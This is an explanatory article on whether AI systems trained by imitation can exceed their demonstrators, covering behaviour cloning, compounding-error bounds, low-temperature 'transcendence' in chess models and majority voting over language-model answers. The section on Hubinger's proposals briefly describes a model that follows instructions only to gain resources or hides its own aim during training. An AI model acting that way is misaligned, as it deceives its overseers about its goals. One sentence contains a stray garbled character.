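# Performance ceilings of AI systems trained to imitate people

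## What imitation training is and what a human-level ceiling means

Imitation learning trains an AI system to copy recorded behaviour. People or programs, called demonstrators, do a task many times, and a learning algorithm fits a model to the records of what they did. Large language models begin this way, since the first stage of their training is predicting text written mostly by people. Some proposals for safe advanced AI would use only this kind of training, and would have the system do only what people do, either alone or with help. A persistent worry about these proposals is that the system may never become more capable than the people it copies.

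### Copying, reward and distillation

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a model to predict what a person did in each recorded situation. For example, a developer might split a few thousand games by a club chess player into pairs, each holding a position and the move the player made there. A neural network takes a position as input and gives every legal move a probability. Training adjusts the network to give the recorded moves more probability. If the network gave a recorded move a 20 per cent chance, the penalty for that position is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6; at 60 per cent, it is about 0.5. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training looks for the policy π that minimises the sum of −ln π(*a* | *s*) over all pairs of positions *s* and recorded moves *a*.

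The training procedure does not take winning into account. If the player once gave away a queen, training makes that blunder more probable in that position, just as it would a brilliant sacrifice. Researchers usually call the source of the data an "expert". *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of the methods by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), also uses the term. But the procedure does not depend on expertise and would run equally well on a beginner's games.

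In reinforcement learning, the program plays games itself and gets a reward, say 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Training makes moves that led to wins more likely and moves that led to losses less likely. Each game provides little information, because the reward is one number after perhaps forty moves and doesn't show which moves earned it or what would have been better. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that the method often needs thousands or millions of steps of interaction, and that imitation usually trains faster and with fewer resources. But the reward measures how well the game turned out, which the recorded moves don't, so a move that no human ever considered will become more likely if it leads to a win.

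Distillation means training a fast model to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger process. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use the word more narrowly, for one neural network learning from another, and they explain how this differs from imitation with the example of a car at a crossroads. An imitator gets a "hard label", which is that the driver turned right. A distilled network gets a "soft label", which is the teacher's confidence in each option, such as 80 per cent right and 20 per cent left. Neither label indicates whether turning right was a good idea. The difference between them shrinks with more data, because a behaviour-cloned model that meets the same crossroads in a hundred records, eighty of them right turns, will also end up near 80 and 20.

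### Why rely on imitation

People have long experience of how other people behave, but very little of the systems that a search for high reward may produce. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) gives an example. A system trained in an environment that rewards following human instructions might accept correction from people, or it might follow instructions only because it expects to gain resources by doing so. Both systems would receive the reward during training, so the reward alone cannot distinguish them.

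Developers who use imitation at least know what they are aiming at. Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues this about imitative amplification, in which a model repeatedly learns to imitate a person who can consult the current model. The idealised end point, called HCH, is a huge tree of people consulting one another. Since the tree consists only of people, and the developers have some control over what those people do, Hubinger hopes that only human judgement would determine what it does.

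This hope could fail because the people in the tree could go wrong, by accident or on purpose. Training might also produce a model that matches people on the training questions while pursuing some aim of its own, so Hubinger adds separate checks to the proposal. Still, an imitator that works as intended does things a person would have done, which makes it easier to trust but also leads people to suspect a ceiling.

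Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, recommend deliberately keeping a general AI system near human ability by capping its memory and processing speed, and perhaps by building in some human biases. But people who propose imitation as a route to advanced AI generally want more than near-human ability.

### Two kinds of competitiveness

Doing nothing is also quite safe, as Hubinger observes, but it doesn't change the situation. A safety proposal therefore has to be competitive as well, which Hubinger splits into two questions.

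- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford to train a system this way without throwing the lead away?
- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do the jobs that people want advanced AI for?

A capability ceiling is a problem of performance rather than cost. If imitation merely cost twice as much as reinforcement learning, a richer developer could pay for it, and cheaper chips would shrink the problem. Money doesn't help in the same way once the system copies its demonstrator well. Even with unlimited data and a flawless learning algorithm, behaviour cloning would only reproduce the demonstrator's policy, so the system's performance would depend on how good that policy is.

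*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date, the last being whether a system can arrive soon enough to matter. A commenter on the LessWrong copy preferred two headings, the difficulty of training a system to succeed at its objective and the usefulness of a system that does succeed. The commenter called the second "objective competitiveness" and considered renaming it "performance competitiveness". The reply was that objective and performance competitiveness can differ, because a system may have an excellent objective and still perform badly after training goes wrong. The ceiling is strictly a worry about the objective, because it concerns whether even a perfect copy would be good enough.

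In Kokotajlo's definition, performance is relative to rival systems, so the same imitator could be competitive one year and far behind a few years later without having changed.

### Which humans, and better at what

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) objects that "human-level" doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities it refers to. Claims about a human-level ceiling are vague in the same two ways.

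"Human-level" can refer to at least four standards. From lowest to highest, they are the average demonstrator, the best single demonstrator, a group of people working together, and all of humanity. The average demonstrator need not be an average human. For example, the average player in a database of grandmaster games is a grandmaster. Scoring higher than the best single demonstrator is called transcendence. The best demonstrator overall may be worse than others at a particular task, so a system could beat every individual overall while losing to a different specialist on each task.

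Definitions of superintelligence differ widely in the performance they require. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared machines with individual human brains and did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, places artificial general intelligence at roughly the level of the median human and superintelligence far above any individual. To qualify as superintelligent, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The report also limits the experts to the tools of 2010. Without a fixed date, the standard would rise as better tools made people more capable.

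The measure matters as much as the bar. An imitator can exceed people in the quality of its judgement, in the breadth of what it can do, in speed, or in the number of copies that run at once. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) covers most of this ground with three types, which Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote:

- Speed superintelligence has the same abilities as a human mind and exercises them far more quickly.
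- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing system.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind.

Bostrom illustrates speed superintelligence with a simulated brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage, in which such a mind reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The thesis might be of ordinary quality. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes collective superintelligence as strongest on tasks that can be divided among many minds working in parallel, and as improving with better organisation as well as larger numbers.

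Bostrom's scheme has no separate type for breadth, but breadth can让 a system surpass individual people without greater depth in any field. One person can learn only a small share of all fields, and people cannot easily combine their skills in one mind. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that an AI system with all those skills would outperform any individual on average across all problems, though perhaps not humanity considered as a single agent.

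Running software fast and copying it take almost no extra effort. In their survey, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list speed among the ordinary reasons for using imitation. When the demonstrator is a slow program, a compact network can learn its behaviour, answer quickly, and handle problems too large for the original. They also state that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert, but they specify that this concerns the quality of the solutions. The ceiling in dispute is therefore mainly on quality, and to a lesser extent on breadth. Kokotajlo counts all three of Bostrom's types towards performance competitiveness, so a system stuck at human quality might still compete on the other two.

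### A thousand fast copies of one good lawyer

Suppose a developer builds a perfect imitator of one good commercial lawyer. It drafts and advises as she would and makes the same mistakes, but it works a hundred times faster, and the developer runs a thousand copies of it.

Together, the copies do as much work in an hour as 100,000 such lawyers. If a lawsuit involves a million documents and each takes a lawyer a minute to read, the copies can read them all in ten minutes, while one lawyer would need more than eight working years.

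If the case depends on an argument the lawyer would never think of, none of her thousand copies will think of it either. They share her training and her blind spots, so a vote among them would come out wrong by a wide margin. Genewein and colleagues point out that running more instances of a system does not make the individual model more intelligent, although a large organisation of instances may be more intelligent than any one of them. They trace the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and to the diversity that comes with specialisation. A thousand identical lawyers could work in parallel but would lack that diversity. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open research question how much a homogeneous group of language models can gain from working together.

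| Compared with | Quality, with no deadline | Breadth | Speed on one piece of work | Total legal output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer herself | Equal | Equal | Far above | Far above |
| The best commercial lawyer alive | Below | Roughly equal | Far above | Far above |
| A firm of 1,000 different lawyers | Below on most specialisms | Below | Far above | About 100 times as much |
| All humanity | Below | Far below | Far above | Below |

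With a single demonstrator, the average and the best are the same person, so the first row covers the two lowest bars. If the developer had trained on a hundred lawyers of mixed ability, those two bars would differ, and it would matter a good deal which of the lawyers the copies resembled.

In Bostrom's terms, the system is a clear case of speed superintelligence only if it imitates everything the lawyer can do with her mind, not just her legal work. It is not a quality superintelligence. It is not a collective superintelligence either, because a thousand commercial lawyers do not outperform every existing institution across many general domains. It also falls well short of the standard set by Genewein and colleagues.

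Two things complicate the table. First, speed can look like quality when there is a deadline. If a brief is due tomorrow, the imitator can put a hundred days of the lawyer's work into it, and the result may well be better than what a more gifted rival writes overnight. It is harder to say whether any amount of extra time would let her find an argument she is blind to. Second, much of a lawyer's work involves waiting for other people, such as witnesses who have to remember and judges who have to read. Genewein and colleagues list real time among the basic limits on any superintelligence, and a trial would not finish a hundred times sooner just because one side thinks faster.

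Participants in the LessWrong discussion of Kokotajlo's post considered a similar case, a system whose useful abilities match those of one person with plenty of time. One of them thought it would be substantially less capable than a full superintelligence. Another agreed, and added that even a narrow program for predicting share prices might outdo such a person by finding relations in the data that are very hard for people to find. That commenter still guessed that trillions of such systems, provided they were safe, would probably solve humanity's ordinary problems very quickly. This would work only if the problems that matter can be divided among workers who are individually no wiser than the people they copy.

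## The argument that an imitator cannot beat its demonstrators

A perfect copy of one lawyer cannot be a better lawyer than she is. The ceiling is less obvious when a system copies many people of mixed ability, since it might take the best from each. The argument that it won't has five premises.

1. The learner matches the demonstrators' distribution. It gives every action the same probability as the demonstrators' records do when put together.
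2. It samples its actions from that distribution unchanged. If a move has a probability of 20 per cent, the learner plays it one time in five.
3. It meets the same kinds of situation in use as in training.
4. It gets no information about quality. The data do not show, even indirectly, which demonstrators or actions were better.
5. Developers use it once per problem and take its output as the answer, not as a part of a larger process.

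If all five hold, the imitator's expected score is at most that of the best demonstrator. This limits only the average, so the imitator can still win some tests by luck. On about a quarter of ten-question tests, an imitator that gets half of all questions right will outscore a demonstrator who gets 60 per cent right, but it will almost certainly lose on a long enough test.

### An average cannot exceed its maximum

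*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves the central step. In its setup, one of *k* demonstrators with policies π₁ to πₖ, picked at random, supplies the answer in each training situation. The imitator has unlimited data and can learn any policy.

Such an imitator ends up at the average of the demonstrators' policies, because of the −ln π(*a* | *s*) penalty that behaviour cloning minimises. Suppose that in some situation 60 per cent of the records show action A and 40 per cent show action B. An imitator that gives A a probability of 0.6 pays an average penalty of 0.67. If it gives A 0.9 instead, the penalty rises to 0.98, because it pays heavily whenever the records show B. The penalty is lowest when the imitator's probabilities equal the frequencies in the records, which are

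π̄(*a* | *s*) = (1/*k*) × [π₁(*a* | *s*) + … + πₖ(*a* | *s*)].

Now let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for action *a* in situation *s*. A policy's expected reward in *s* is the sum of π(*a* | *s*) × *r*(*s*, *a*) over all actions. This sum is linear in the policy, so the reward of an average of policies is the average of their rewards. Writing *R* for the expected reward over all the situations in a test,

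*R*(π̄) = (1/*k*) × [*R*(π₁) + … + *R*(πₖ)] ≤ the largest *R*(πᵢ).

The inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it.

Suppose three demonstrators get 40, 50 and 60 per cent of exam questions right. For each question, the imitator in effect picks one of them at random and answers as that person would. It gets (40 + 50 + 60)/3 = 50 per cent right, ten points below the best demonstrator. If the best demonstrator supplied half of the records and the others a quarter each, the imitator would get 52.5 per cent right. It could match the best demonstrator only if all three were equally good.

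The proof depends on Zhang and colleagues' assumption that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer every question. They note that an imitator might otherwise beat the best demonstrator. Suppose each of the three answered only questions in a field they knew well. The records would then consist mostly of good answers, and the imitator could beat all three on a mixed exam. The fourth premise rules this out, because the choice of who answers would carry information about quality.

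Zhang and colleagues' proof also covers only a single decision. In a task with many steps, the ceiling can fail unless the imitator matches the demonstrators' whole sequences of actions. Suppose a task has two steps that must both go right. One demonstrator always gets the first step right and the second wrong, and another does the reverse, so both score zero. An imitator that picks one of their policies at random at each step gets each step right half the time and succeeds in a quarter of its attempts. Mixing step by step can also make an imitator worse than its demonstrators. If one driver always passes a tree on the left and another always passes it on the right, an imitator that keeps choosing between them may set off to the left, swerve back and hit the tree.

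An imitator that takes account of its earlier actions, by contrast, carries on like a demonstrator who took the same ones. It continues like the driver who goes left if it set off to the left, and like the demonstrator who gets the second step wrong if it got the first one right. Its sequences have the same distribution as if it had picked one demonstrator at the start and copied that person throughout, so the averaging argument applies to whole sequences as well as to single answers. Language models work this way because they predict each word from the text before it.

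### Why real imitators often do worse than the people they copy

Real imitators often fall short of even the average demonstrator. An imitator is trained on situations that the demonstrator got into, but in use it faces situations that its own actions have led to. For example, a careful driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so her records contain few examples of steering back. An imitator that drifts slightly is therefore likely to choose a worse action next and drift further. The standard term for this mismatch between training and use is covariate shift (*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, 2025).

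*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on the damage from these compounding errors. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the imitator departs from the demonstrator's action with probability ε, measured over the situations the demonstrator encounters. The imitator's expected total cost is then at most *T*²ε higher than the demonstrator's.

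With 50 steps and an ε of 0.001, the bound is 2.5, out of a maximum total cost of 50. A rough derivation is short if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. The imitator has 50 chances to slip, so the probability that it slips at all is at most 50 × 0.001, or 5 per cent. After a slip it might do everything wrong, for a total cost of at most 50, and 5 per cent of 50 is 2.5. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound. At 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000, which is the maximum possible cost, so the bound guarantees nothing.

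*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that this quadratic growth can happen, citing an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time. During training the model always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous prediction, so one mistake can spoil many later ones. For 50 steps and an ε of 0.001, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 1.2 expected mistakes, compared with 0.05 if mistakes did not spread.

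Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations. It then does the task itself, and the demonstrator records what they would have done in each situation it reached. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In the driving example, the demonstrator would now show how to steer back from the edge of the road. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on two video games, Super Tux Kart with a human demonstrator and Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as demonstrator.

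If ε is the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, the extra cost is at most *uT*ε, plus a constant in DAgger's guarantee. Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. When *u* is 1, the bound in the example is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, a fiftieth of the earlier bound.

That comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage. The situations the learner gets into are probably stranger than the demonstrator's and may be harder to imitate in, so ε may not stay at 0.001. *u* also depends on the task. It is small if the demonstrator can recover from a mistake within a few steps, but if one wrong turn takes the car over a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound is no better than before. DAgger also doesn't raise the ceiling. The demonstrator's corrections record what the demonstrator would do,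 which may not be what works best, so they only help the learner get closer to the demonstrator's performance.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

Plain behaviour cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests, as Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the main result. It assumes that training minimises the −ln π penalty and that the demonstrator's policy is among those the model could learn. If there are *N* such policies and *n* complete demonstrations, then with probability 1 − δ

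*D*² ≤ 2 ln(*N*/δ)/*n*.

*D* is the Hellinger distance between the imitator's and the demonstrator's probability distributions over whole sequences, and it measures how far apart the two distributions are. If each sequence gets a score between 0 and 1, the imitator's expected score is at most *D* below the demonstrator's. The formula does not include the length of the task.

With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 99 per cent confidence, *D* is about 0.06. An imitator of someone who succeeds 60 per cent of the time would succeed at least 54 per cent of the time, whether the task had ten steps or a thousand. A million demonstrations would cut the largest possible shortfall to 0.6 percentage points. This assumes that the number of possible policies stays fixed as the task gets longer, which is reasonable if the model uses the same network at every step.

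The length drops out because the −ln π penalties for the steps of a sequence add up to −ln of the probability of the whole sequence. Training therefore fits whole sequences, and a longer demonstration provides more evidence. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which takes the error per step as given. Suppose there is enough data to keep the chance of any mistake during a task at 5 per cent. That chance is the same for a task of 500 steps as for one of 50, so the error per step is ten times smaller in the longer task. If each step can cost up to 1, the bound on the extra cost rises from 2.5 to 25, in proportion to the length rather than its square.

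In practice, the model often cannot learn the demonstrator's exact policy. A small model cannot represent everything in the text of the internet, for instance, and a robot may lack information that its demonstrator had. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the length of the task then matters again. Even if the model could learn a policy close to the demonstrator's, training can produce one whose squared distance from the demonstrator's is about *T* times as large. Leaving constants aside, a model that could have come within 0.01 of its demonstrator might end up about 0.3 away on a text of 1,000 words, and so lose perhaps thirty points instead of at most one. Every training objective that adds up a separate loss for each step has this problem. The data contain enough information to avoid it, but the only complete solution that Rohatgi and colleagues give takes far too much computation to be practical.

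Robots have a further difficulty because an action such as a steering angle can take any value. The imitator's angle will nearly always differ slightly from the demonstrator's, whereas a word or chess move comes from a fixed list and can be matched exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error in continuous actions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the physical system damps small disturbances by itself. The proof applies to simple imitators, whose actions vary smoothly with the current situation and depend on nothing else.

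More complicated imitators can avoid this growth, for example by committing to several actions at a time. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. In a simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, committing to four or eight actions at once reduced the errors considerably, but sending no control signal did better in the end than any learned policy. If the physical system amplifies disturbances, in some cases no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations avoids exponential growth.

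### What follows if a premise fails

Better data and better training can bring an imitator up to the average of its demonstrators. It can beat the best of them only if at least one of the five premises is false.

An imperfect match to the demonstrators could help by accident. A model too small to learn every player's odd habits might learn mainly what the players have in common, and so could play better than any one of them. But a close match leaves little room for this, because the distance *D* limits gains as well as losses. An imitator at a distance of 0.06 from the three exam-takers' combined distribution scores at most 56 per cent, which is still below the best of them.

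A developer can also change how the imitator chooses its answers, for instance by having it always give the most probable one. If the demonstrators' right answers agree and their wrong answers differ, the right answer will often be the most probable, and the imitator may beat every demonstrator. If most of the demonstrators share a mistake, the imitator will make that mistake every time.

When an imitator faces a kind of situation that the demonstrators' records don't cover, its performance depends on how it generalises from those records. It may do worse than every demonstrator, or it may combine what different demonstrators knew.

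An imitator need not copy the average if its developer has information about the quality of the demonstrations. If the developer knew only the three exam-takers' overall scores, training on the best one's answers alone would raise the imitator only to 60 per cent. If the developer also knew which individual answers were right, the imitator could score higher. Some methods try to infer what counts as good from the behaviour itself. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the reward the demonstrator seems to be pursuing and then trains a policy to pursue it. The policy may do better than the demonstrator.

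The last premise fails when the imitator becomes one part of a larger process. An imitator that solves a problem half the time has a 99.9 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Picking out the successful attempt requires a reliable check, which is itself a source of information about quality. Copies of the imitator could also work on separate parts of a problem, or help a person working on it. If a new model then learns to imitate the whole process, the process becomes the demonstrator. The ceiling argument still applies, but the new model's limit is the performance of the process, which may be well above that of any person in it.

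## Averaging out individual mistakes

An imitator that exactly matches a group of chess players reproduces each player's odd mistakes as often as they occur in the records. If it instead plays the most common move in every position, many of those mistakes disappear, because few other players would have made them. The imitator is trained the same way and violates only the second premise of the ceiling argument, that it samples its actions from the distribution unchanged.

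Zhang and colleagues define transcendence with the expected reward *R* from the ceiling argument. An imitator with policy π̂ transcends demonstrators π₁ to πₖ when

*R*(π̂) > the largest *R*(πᵢ).

The comparison includes only the people in the data. So an imitator that plays better than every beginner it copied has transcended them, no matter how many club players could beat it.

### How low temperature works as a vote

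The sampling temperature, τ, decides how strongly a model favours its most probable output. If the model gives action *a* a probability of *p*(*a*), it chooses *a* with probability

*p*(*a*)^(1/τ) / [sum of *p*(*b*)^(1/τ) over all actions *b*].

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Below 1, the exponent shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones, and near zero the model always picks the most probable action. Zhang and colleagues' proofs use a slightly different formula, with exp(*p*(*a*)/τ) in place of *p*(*a*)^(1/τ), but it has the same limit as τ approaches zero.

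Because the imitator's probabilities match how often the group chooses each action, its most probable action is the one that would win a vote. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, though the winner only needs more votes than any other action.

Suppose a position has seven plausible moves. Every player finds the best one 40 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other six at random, so each of those is played 10 per cent of the time. An imitator sampling at a temperature of 1 finds the best move as often as the players do. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the best move, because that is the most probable one.

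Now suppose that 45 per cent of the players fall for the same tempting blunder, one of the six wrong moves, while the rest play as before. The blunder's share rises to 50.5 per cent and the best move's share falls to 22 per cent, so the top choice is now always wrong.

| Chance of playing the best move | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.25 | τ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes scattered at random | 40% | 73% | 98% | 100% |
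| 45 per cent of players share a blunder | 22% | 15% | 3% | 0% |

In the second row, the 55 per cent of players who play as before still find the best move four times in ten. The imitator already does worse than these players at a temperature of 1, and lowering the temperature widens the gap. A much smaller group would be enough to make the blunder win the vote. If a share *x* of the players always blunders, the blunder gets *x* + 0.1(1 − *x*) of the votes and the best move gets 0.4(1 − *x*), so the blunder wins once *x* passes about 23 per cent.

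Zhang and colleagues prove that some low temperature produces transcendence exactly when the top-choice policy beats every demonstrator. They also show that a single demonstrator can be enough. If a player knows the best move everywhere but sometimes plays a random one, the imitator can vote among that player's choices on different occasions and remove the random moves. With several demonstrators, the vote can be correct even if each of them usually gets the position wrong. Suppose two players each choose the correct move 45 per cent of the time. The other 55 per cent of the time, one plays a wrong move on the left of the board and the other plays a wrong move on the right. Averaged across both players, the correct move gets 45 per cent and each wrong move gets 27.5 per cent.

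### The ChessFormer experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested this on games from Lichess, a free online chess site. They trained several transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, each with 50 million parameters. The data came from about a billion games played between January and October 2023, but they trained each model only on games by players rated up to a certain cap. ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500 are named after their caps. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should win about 95 per cent of the points.

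Each game was a string of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", ending with the result, and the models learned to predict the next character. They had no access to a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model was tested in 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. Zhang and colleagues had estimated the strength of those levels from several hundred games on Lichess. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

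At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above any player in their training data. They exceeded their rating caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap.

The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001. For every move it made, they sampled 100 alternatives from the same model at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate how each would affect the chance of winning. Low temperature raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised how often the model chose Stockfish's top move, from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. In one illustrated position, White has pinned a black rook to the queen, and only one rook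 move avoids losing a lot of material. Lowering the temperature concentrates the model's choices on that move.

Their explanation for ChessFormer 1500 is that its data were less diverse. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble an error-prone 2000. To measure diversity, they took positions with more than 100 recorded moves and calculated the entropy of the choices,

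−[sum of *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*) over all moves *a*] / log₂(number of legal moves).

The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. It fell as the rating cap rose, which fits the explanation.

This is weak support, though. Most positions after about the sixteenth move occur only once in the data, so the measure covers mainly openings, while many decisive blunders come later. Entropy also doesn't reflect which moves are good. If the best move and the blunder in the example above swapped their shares of the votes, the entropy would be the same, but the vote would go from always wrong to always right. The experiment also doesn't separate a lack of diversity from the possibility that a small network playing from text alone might get no further than about 1500, whatever it learned from.

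Zhang and colleagues controlled the diversity of the demonstrators directly in an artificial task. They built five demonstrators by adding random noise to a correct rule for sorting data into ten classes, and trained a simple model on their labels. The model outperformed the best demonstrator when the demonstrators differed a lot and the temperature was low. Low temperature also improved the scores of several language models on questions about Wikipedia passages. That test compared each model only with itself at other temperatures, so it doesn't show that any of them outperformed the people who wrote its training text.

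### Maia's ratings

The idea for the study came from Maia, an earlier set of nine chess networks, each trained on games within a narrow rating band. In a blog post on their work, Zhang and colleagues write that they had noticed a version of Maia playing at about 1500 after training only on games by players rated 1100 to 1200. According to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the network plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero.

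In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing the 1100 version of Maia to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. They say that each version plays above the rating band it learned from. Three of the versions have played as bots on Lichess for years, but their rapid ratings from May and June 2024 support this claim for only two of them.

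| Bot | Players in its data | Its own rapid rating | Distance from the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess bot maia1 | 1100–1200 | 1530 | 330 above |
| Lichess bot maia5 | 1500–1600 | 1662 | 62 above |
| Lichess bot maia9 | 1900–2000 | 1751–1761 | About 145 below |

The demonstrators of maia1 and maia9 are 800 points apart, but the bots differ by only about 225. Ratings for different speeds of chess are not directly comparable, but the pattern is similar in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. On Lichess, maia1 had a blitz rating of 1446 in May 2024, while maia9 had 1644 that June and 1686 in April 2026. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives an earlier blitz rating of 1487 for maia1.

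Strong players make fewer careless mistakes for a vote to remove. They also calculate several moves ahead, which a network that picks its move in one step may not imitate well. This would explain why maia9 is worse than its demonstrators rather than just no better. Some evidence for this comes from Allie, a later chess model built by a different group. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained Allie on 91 million human games and tested it against more than 2,000 people. When Allie also searched through possible continuations, it matched opponents rated 2500 almost perfectly, while the versions without search matched them much less well.

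The bots' ratings may also understate their strength. A player on the Lichess forum complained of getting the same openings every time, and sometimes almost the same game. Someone who finds a way to beat such an opponent can repeat it.

### Voting over a language model's answers

Sampling at low temperature only approximates a vote when an action has several parts. ChessFormer writes its moves one character at a time, so at a temperature near zero it picks the most popular next character, not the most popular move. Suppose 30 per cent of players would move a bishop to b5, written "Bb5", and the rest would split evenly between four knight moves. "Bb5" is the most popular move, but 70 per cent of players' moves begin with "N", so the model moves a knight. The problem is larger for language models because many different explanations can lead to the same answer.

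Self-consistency avoids this by counting only the final answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave a model a few worked examples, had it write 40 separate solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. They expected correct solutions to reach the same answer more often than faulty ones, which can go wrong in many ways.

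On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5 per cent with a single solution at a temperature of zero and 74.4 per cent with the method, so voting over answers improved accuracy well beyond what low temperature alone achieved. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, rose only from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues did not train the models any further or tell them which answers were right, so the gain needed no reward signal. But they compared each model with its own single answers, not with the people who wrote its training text, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate transcendence. The method requires answers that are easy to compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice options.

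### Where voting stops helping

With enough samples, a vote settles on the most common answer to each question. Its accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions on which the most common answer is right. Two groups might each have members who average 60 per cent on a yes-or-no exam. In the first group, everyone has an independent 60 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, so a large vote gets nearly everything right. In the second, everyone knows the same 60 per cent of the answers and has the same misconceptions about the rest, so the vote scores 60 per cent however many people take part.

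Shared errors are common on hard questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 answers from each of two small language models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7 per cent for Llama-3-8B. For example, if a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, a vote among 64 samples will be right only about 17 per cent of the time.

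Voting still improved both models' average accuracy slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama, because the gains on some questions were larger than the typical loss. A user who knew which questions to vote on could do much better, but strong agreement among the samples was a poor guide. In the group of questions where each model's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5 per cent of the time for Qwen and 28.6 per cent for Llama. These rates may not apply to current systems, which are far stronger than either model.

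Models that reason at length before answering make fewer mistakes, but their wrong answers match more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model with a reasoning mode that users can turn on or off. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model matched was 38 per cent with reasoning off and 51 per cent with it on. The chance rose for both sizes on all five sets of problems tested.

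With reasoning on, there were fewer mistakes to correct, but voting among eight samples still closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score on MATH-500, roughly the same share as with reasoning off. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers the model seemed more confident in, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and problem set clearly beat a plain vote.

Adding variety to the samples may not help either. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites an argument that this kind of variety does not raise the ceiling on majority voting if the errors stay just as correlated.

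### Better games without new moves

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this kind of improvement "skill denoising" and states that it works as long as the demonstrators' errors are uncorrelated. In fact, it also works when errors are partly correlated, provided the right answer remains the most common. The taxonomy does not include "skill discovery", in which a system learns something that none of its demonstrators could do. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe ChessFormer's improvement as the removal of errors and state that it offers no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

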